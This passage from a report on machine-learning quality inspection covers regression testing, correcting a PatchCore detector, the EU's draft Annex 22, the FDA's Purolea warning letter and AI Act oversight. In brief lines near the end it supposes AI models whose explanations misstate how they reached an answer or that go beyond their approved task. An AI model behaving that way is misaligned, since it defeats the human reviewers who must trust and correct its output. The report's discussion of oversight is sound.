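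In *Trimming the Risk*, Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2024) studied the extreme case, in which a model labels its own training data. They tested inspection systems for glass bottles and for printing on popsicle sticks. One filter removed images on which the model had low confidence, and a second removed images that differed greatly from the original data. Fewer than 9% of the wrong labels got past the filters, and the updated models performed up to 14% better on production data.

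These filters make self-labelling safer for small changes. But the second filter discards the images that look most unfamiliar, so people still have to label those, and a new resin could produce many of them.

### Corrections that break something else

Training a model on new cracks may change how it classifies old scratches, even if all the labels are correct. Engineers can check for this with a regression set, a fixed collection of parts or images with ground truth that they never use for training and run through every new version of the model.

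The total score can improve even when the new version misses defects that the old one caught. Suppose the set contains 400 defective parts, of which the old version catches 380 and the new version catches 384. The new version finds 12 that the old one missed, but misses 8 that the old one found. If all 8 have the same missing clip, the plant should not release the new version. Engineers should therefore list every part whose result changed and examine each new miss. Even if there are no new misses among the 400 parts, the clean-test formula supports only the claim that the new version introduces misses in fewer than about 0.75% of such cases.

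Engineers also have to maintain the test set. After the resin change, a thin line may be a crack, so they have to check whether old images labelled "harmless mark" are still labelled correctly for current production. Otherwise a model that has learned the new rule would score worse for it. They should add new parts after each change and keep rare old ones as long as the plant makes the product. If they repeatedly adjust the model to pass the test set, they also need a second set that they use only before release.

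Abbassi and colleagues validated each update on a mix of original and recent images. The updates did not reduce performance on the original validation data.

### Correcting a detector without retraining

Retraining a model usually requires a machine-learning engineer, but the quality engineer sees its mistakes every day. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) proposes a way for the quality engineer to correct the model directly.

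Their method uses PatchCore, a detector that learns only from good parts. A network divides each image into 784 patches and describes each patch with 1,536 numbers. The detector stores a selection of patches from good images in a memory bank. For a new image *x*, it calculates

score(*x*) = max *d*₉(*p*)

where *d*₉(*p*) is the average distance from patch *p* to its nine nearest neighbours in the bank, and the maximum is over all patches in the image. A high score means that at least one patch looks unlike anything in the bank.

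If the detector flags a good part, the engineer marks it "normal" and the software adds its patches to the bank. Similar parts then get lower scores immediately. A "novelty gate" limits duplicates by adding only patches that are further from the bank than a typical good patch. If the detector misses a defect, the software removes five stored patches near the defective image's most unusual patch.

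The researchers tested the method on 15 kinds of product and material from a public collection, with 20 random splits of the test images for each. They used 70% of the images for corrections and kept 30% to measure the effect. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random defective image scores higher than a random good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The largest gains came when the detector started with only ten good images, as on a new line. Corrections significantly improved 12 of the 15 categories and significantly harmed none. They closed a median of 66% of the gap to a detector with the full training set, but the results varied widely:

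| Starting from ten images | Before corrections | After corrections | Full training set, no corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal nut | 0.677 | 0.927 | 0.900 |
| Toothbrush | 0.732 | 0.904 | 0.826 |
| Screw | 0.467 | 0.671 | 0.870 |
| Capsule | 0.560 | 0.699 | 0.940 |

Detectors that already had the full training set gained less. With the gate, scores rose significantly in four categories, including toothbrushes (from 0.826 to 0.927) and metal nuts (from 0.900 to 0.989), but fell significantly for metal grids, by 0.031. Without the gate, scores fell significantly in four categories.

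In every category that got worse, the score on the images used for corrections still rose. An engineer who looked only at that score would have thought the corrections were working. This is strong evidence for keeping a set of images that nobody uses for corrections.

The method is also much better at preventing false rejects than escapes. When the researchers corrected only missed defects on toothbrushes, AUROC fell slightly, from 0.826 to 0.814. A second memory bank for known defects made the detector much worse on pills and screws. Better separation between good and defective parts could let a plant lower its threshold and catch more defects. But an engineer can't rely on this detector to find similar cracks after showing it one it missed.

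The reviewer was simulated, was always right, and saw only images that the detector had misjudged. The researchers estimate that a typical session takes 13 to 20 minutes, but a real engineer would also have to look through correct flags and would not have a list of missed defects. Mistakes could also harm the detector, because one defective part marked "normal" can add as many as 784 patches to a bank that starts with only 78. Abbas and colleagues therefore call for a trial to measure operators' error rate before plants use the method with so few images. Until then, a plant could let engineers make corrections on a copy and release it only after it passes the regression set.

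### A plan for new yarns and dyes

The carpet system that Erkinov proposes would have to handle new yarn lots, dye batches and patterns. Staff would refresh its stored patches of good carpet on a schedule and investigate any sudden change in the flag rate. Carpets with complicated patterns might each need their own reference model. The original detector would keep running after the plant had trained models to recognise particular faults. If those models gave only low-confidence results for a patch that the detector scored as highly unusual, an inspector would examine it.

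This is a sensible design for frequent, expected changes, but nobody has yet tested it in a mill. The refresh is the riskiest step. If a new dye leaves faint streaks and staff add that carpet to the reference set, the detector will accept streaks from then on. An inspector should approve new material before it enters the set. Refreshing the set when each dye batch arrives would also be safer than refreshing it monthly, because the detector would not spend weeks comparing new carpet with old colours.

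### Design principles

- Require people to declare changes before they happen. Otherwise the plant may learn about a new resin from customer complaints.
- Write down the release limits before the comparison. Manual inspection is expensive, and managers who want it to end will be tempted to accept a model that narrowly fails.
- Get ground truth by a method that does not depend on the model's verdict, so that its mistakes do not become the labels for the next version.
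- Test each version on parts made after its training data. A version tested on parts from the same days can pass by recognising those parts.
- Count newly broken cases separately, because a higher total can hide the loss of a rare but dangerous defect.
- Reduce audits slowly and restore them after one bad result. A lucky run can otherwise leave the plant with too few audits to notice a fall in detection.
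- Keep the previous version and a working manual method, with people trained to use it. Without them, a plant that discovers a failing model has to choose between stopping the line and shipping parts that nobody has properly checked.

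## What regulators require of human review

Most manufacturers can decide how often to audit a model and when to retest it. Drug makers have less freedom, because government inspectors check that they follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), a set of rules on running a plant, testing its products and keeping records. In July 2025, European regulators published a draft addition to these rules that deals with machine learning.

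### The draft rules for drug makers

Inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the six-page draft, *Annex 22*, with PIC/S, an international association of drug inspectorates. *Annex 22* covers "critical" uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A camera system that decides which vials of an injectable drug to reject would be a critical use.

Before the model goes into use, a process expert has to set the results it must achieve in its test. Section 4.3 requires these to be at least as good as those of the process it replaces. If inspectors find 90% of defective vials, the model has to find at least 90%. To show this with 95% confidence, it would have to catch at least 188 out of 200 defective vials. A model with a true detection rate of 95% would do so about four times in five.

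The plant also has to know how well its inspectors perform. In the trade-press article *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, Drapeau (2026) points out that most companies have never measured this. If a plant tested its inspectors on 200 defective vials and they found 180, their true detection rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 94%. The rule is also easier to meet where manual inspection is poor.

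Section 6.4 normally forbids testing a model on the same physical objects used to train it. This would rule out the random split that made the gearbox test so easy.

Under Section 9.2, if the model's confidence is very low, the plant should consider having it return "undecided" instead of a verdict. This helps with ambiguous vials but does not catch mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

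Once the model is in use, section 10.1 puts it under change control, a formal procedure for recording and assessing changes. The procedure covers the whole process, including the physical objects the model examines, so a new type of glass counts as a change even if the software stays the same. The plant may decide not to retest the model, but it must fully justify that decision.

Sections 10.3 and 10.4 require the plant to check regularly, using defined measures of drift, that incoming data still fall within the range the model is meant for, and to monitor the model's performance on the metrics from its test. If those metrics include the detection rate, someone has to examine vials that the model accepted. The draft gives no method or sample size for this.

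### Less testing in exchange for more review

Sections 3.3 and 10.5 apply when a model gives input to a person's decision and the company has reduced its testing of the model. The company must describe the operator's responsibility, and monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any other manual process. It must also keep records of the reviews. A person may have to review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is and how much testing the model has had.

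Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes this as a trade in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. In Bhandari's experience, companies find the human side harder because they have far more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

Relying on human review in place of some model testing is safe only if reviewers catch the mistakes that the missing tests would have revealed. A company that wants to test a model less should therefore measure how well its reviewers catch that model's mistakes.

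Some mistakes can't be seen in any single output. One of Bhandari's clients had a tool that read reports of deviations, which are departures from the approved process, and proposed a risk level for each. The quality team approved every rating, and each one looked reasonable. When Bhandari and the client later compared several months of results by site, they found that the tool had rated every deviation from one site as medium or low, though some should have been high. That site did packaging, but the tool had learned from a sterile manufacturing site and gave lower ratings to reports that lacked familiar words such as "sterile".

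A simple count could have raised suspicion early. If 20% of deviations are normally high risk, a site with the same mix has only about a 1% chance of producing 20 reports in a row with none rated high, although a single low rating would be unremarkable. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before staff use the tool at a site it was not trained on. This is one consultant's account of one client, with no figures, but it shows why a plant should look for patterns across outputs even if a person approves each one.

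### Continuously learning and generative models

The draft covers only models that are static (frozen) and deterministic (always giving the same output for the same input). Other models "should not be used in critical GMP applications".

Because models must be static, a drug maker could not use a self-retraining system like Uddeholm's for a critical decision. It could still retrain a model on a schedule and release each version separately. But if it retrained every five batches, as in the study of Merck's chip-chemicals plant, it would have to document and evaluate a new version about every week and a half.

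The requirement that models be deterministic could also affect some image classifiers. The tool-wear system estimated its uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network, so the same image could produce slightly different scores. Engineers could probably solve this by using the same random numbers every time.

The draft excludes generative AI and large language models from critical uses. Drug makers may use them for other work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

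Many companies objected to this exclusion. The draft received about 1,300 comments, according to meeting notes from EMA (2026). In *Good manufacturing practice*, its page on a later workshop, EMA acknowledges that the responses suggested support for allowing generative AI and says it is still considering what to do.

Drapeau sets out the difficulties with language models in critical work:

- A drug maker cannot check whether its test documents were in the model's training data.
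- If the model explains an answer, the explanation is more generated text and may not reflect how it produced the answer.
- A high probability for the next word does not mean that the statement is true.
- The supplier may change the model without the drug maker noticing.

Drapeau still thinks AI could be put to critical use, because drug makers already depend on people, whose answers also vary from day to day. Companies manage this variation with training, procedures and monitoring. Drapeau's model is the aseptic process simulation, in which staff carry out all their usual tasks but fill containers with a nutrient medium instead of the drug. This tests the people, equipment and room together. A company could similarly qualify a particular person to use a particular version of an AI system for one defined task, and reassess if the person, version or task changed.

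Comparing human review to a process simulation is sensible, but a false statement in a report does not become more visible with time, as contamination does when it grows in the medium until staff can see it. A company can therefore test its reviewers only if it already knows which statements are false.

EMA held a workshop on these questions on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Experts presented evidence on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed it in private on the second. EMA had asked how reliably guardrails, meaning technical limits on a model's behaviour, can prevent or detect invented data, and what human oversight would still be necessary. It also asked whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

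Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, so the provisions described here could still change. *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*, a summary of the inspectors' work plan, gives the end of 2026 as the target for sending a final text to the European Commission.

### The Purolea warning letter

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has acted against a company for failing to review what AI produced. It inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, from 28 to 30 October 2025, and published its findings in a warning letter dated 2 April 2026 (FDA, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab MARCS-CMS 722591*, 2026).

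The owner told investigators that the company used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, to help comply with FDA rules. The agents wrote the specifications for its drugs, its procedures and its master production or control records, which set out how to make and check each product. The company did not check that these documents were accurate and met the rules. The FDA treated this as a violation of the regulation that makes a drug maker's quality unit responsible for approving procedures and specifications.

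The quality unit had also failed to ensure that:

- the company had procedures and followed them
- someone reviewed the batch records before releasing a drug
- the company had adequate controls on production

Investigators found that Purolea had sold drugs without first validating its process, that is, without gathering evidence that the process reliably makes a product of the required quality. The owner replied that the company had not known validation was required because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

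Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter. If it resumes and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear every output or recommendation. The FDA also told the company to explain how it would verify the quality of drugs still on the market, and to notify the FDA before restarting production. The agency recommended hiring a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation, and gave the company 15 working days to respond.

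If the agents wrote a wrong specification, a competent reviewer could catch it by comparing the document with the regulations. The missing process validation was an omission error, and a reviewer who only checked the agents' documents for mistakes might not notice it. To find it, the reviewer would need a list of the legal requirements from a source other than the agents.

Purolea also had serious problems besides its use of AI. Investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in the plant, and the company released drugs without testing them for microbes. The case is therefore weak evidence about how AI affects a well-run factory. It also concerned generated documents rather than a model's predictions on a production line, so it does not establish how the FDA would judge an inspector who approved a classifier's incorrect result.

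NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) describes this as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. According to Manufacturing Chemist, another trade publication, it appears to be the first to name AI misuse in drug manufacturing as a violation in its own right. A lawyer interviewed in Eglovitch's *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) did not think the letter meant the agency opposes AI.

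### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems in many industries. Article 14 requires companies that develop such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
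- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

Article 26 requires companies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The AutoCAMS experiments suggest that experiencing a wrong diagnosis in advance reduces automation bias much more than a warning in the manual, which would achieve little. A developer could therefore include examples of the system's mistakes in the training material, and a factory could make sure that every reviewer has encountered some before starting work.

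Few factory models have to meet Article 14, which applies to high-risk systems. According to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, AI in products is high-risk if it meets two conditions. The system must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or be such a product itself, and those laws must require an outside body to assess the product.

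The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, clarified that a safety component is one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. According to its introduction, systems intended only for quality control unrelated to safety do not have a safety function. A model that detects scratches on plastic housings would therefore not normally be high-risk.

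A model used to check brake discs for cracks is a harder case, since a missed crack could kill someone. The model would probably not be high-risk either, because it stays in the factory and is not a component of the disc. Other laws would still make the manufacturer responsible for selling a safe brake.

The Act also has a separate list of high-risk uses, including AI that monitors and evaluates employees. An AI system that rates a plant's inspectors from their clicks and override records could therefore come under the high-risk rules even if the plant's inspection model does not.

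Companies that use AI, even ordinary factory models, must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, taking into account the staff's experience and the setting in which they use the system. The 2026 amendment clarifies that companies do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### New dates and rules for machinery

The amendment postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also moved machinery to a part of the Act where Article 14 does not apply directly. The European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the separate EU law on machinery by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers should then not need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine.

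| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The new Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as evaluating employees |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products such as pressure equipment and medical devices; new AI requirements for machinery |

The January date comes from a correction to the Machinery Regulation listed by IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy. High-risk systems already on the market when the AI Act's rules take effect are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

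The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), already covers safety functions that learn, such as a camera system that stops a robot when a person comes too close and keeps adjusting how it recognises people. An outside body must assess such a system before the manufacturer can sell it. The manufacturer's risk assessment must consider how the system's behaviour is expected to develop, and must set limits for the safety function. Neither the machine's learning nor an operator may change its settings in a way that could create a hazard.

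The machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe. It must record data on its safety decisions, and these records must remain available for a year.

These rules rely much less on human review than the draft rules for drug makers do. A robot may have to stop within a fraction of a second, so nobody can approve each decision first. People set the limits in advance, examine the records and correct the system when necessary.

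### Responsibility for errors that reviewers cannot see

Drapeau objects that where regulators rely on a person to review generative AI output, that person may be answerable for mistakes that are almost impossible to find. The reviewer sees a finished document without a reliable record of how the model produced it, and a false statement may be worded as confidently as a true one. Automation bias makes false statements even harder to notice. Yet the person who signs the document remains responsible for all of it, even when a model did part of the work.

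Inspection has the same problem. An inspector who reviews only flagged parts cannot catch escapes, so holding the inspector responsible for them would not prevent any. A manager who decides how many accepted parts to audit has more influence over how soon the plant notices a problem.

Drapeau replies that companies can test reviewers on specific, known failures. A company could give a reviewer documents containing an invented reference, an altered fact or an unsupported claim about the cause of a deviation, and allow only the usual time to read them. It could also test whether the reviewer notices when a model has gone beyond its approved task. The results would show much more about the reviewer's ability to catch errors than a certificate for attending a course on AI risk.

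The AutoCAMS experiments support testing each kind of failure separately, because practice with missed alarms did not help students recognise wrong diagnoses. But separate tests take time. If a reviewer finds all 20 errors in a set of 20 documents, their true miss rate for that kind of error could still be as high as 14% by the clean-test formula. Testing four kinds of failure this way takes 80 documents, or more than 13 hours per reviewer at ten minutes each. If the supplier updates the model every month and the company retests every reviewer each time, the testing could cost more than the model saves.

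A company could reduce this work by seeding only a few errors every week. It could then repeat the full test, with some correct documents mixed in, only after a major change.

These tests cannot cover failures nobody has thought of. Bhandari's client could have tested its quality team on individual deviation reports with obvious mistakes, and the team might have passed while approving the packaging site's ratings. Finding the problem with those ratings required comparing results across sites, and no reviewer had that task.

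The reply therefore answers only part of the objection. A company can reasonably hold reviewers responsible for a kind of error if they have shown that they can find it and have the evidence, time and authority to act on it. Managers have to take responsibility for other errors by auditing accepted outputs, looking for patterns and limiting what the model may decide. The draft Annex 22 includes parts of this approach, such as monitoring both the model and the operator. However, a company could still keep complete records of its reviews without knowing how many errors the reviewers miss.
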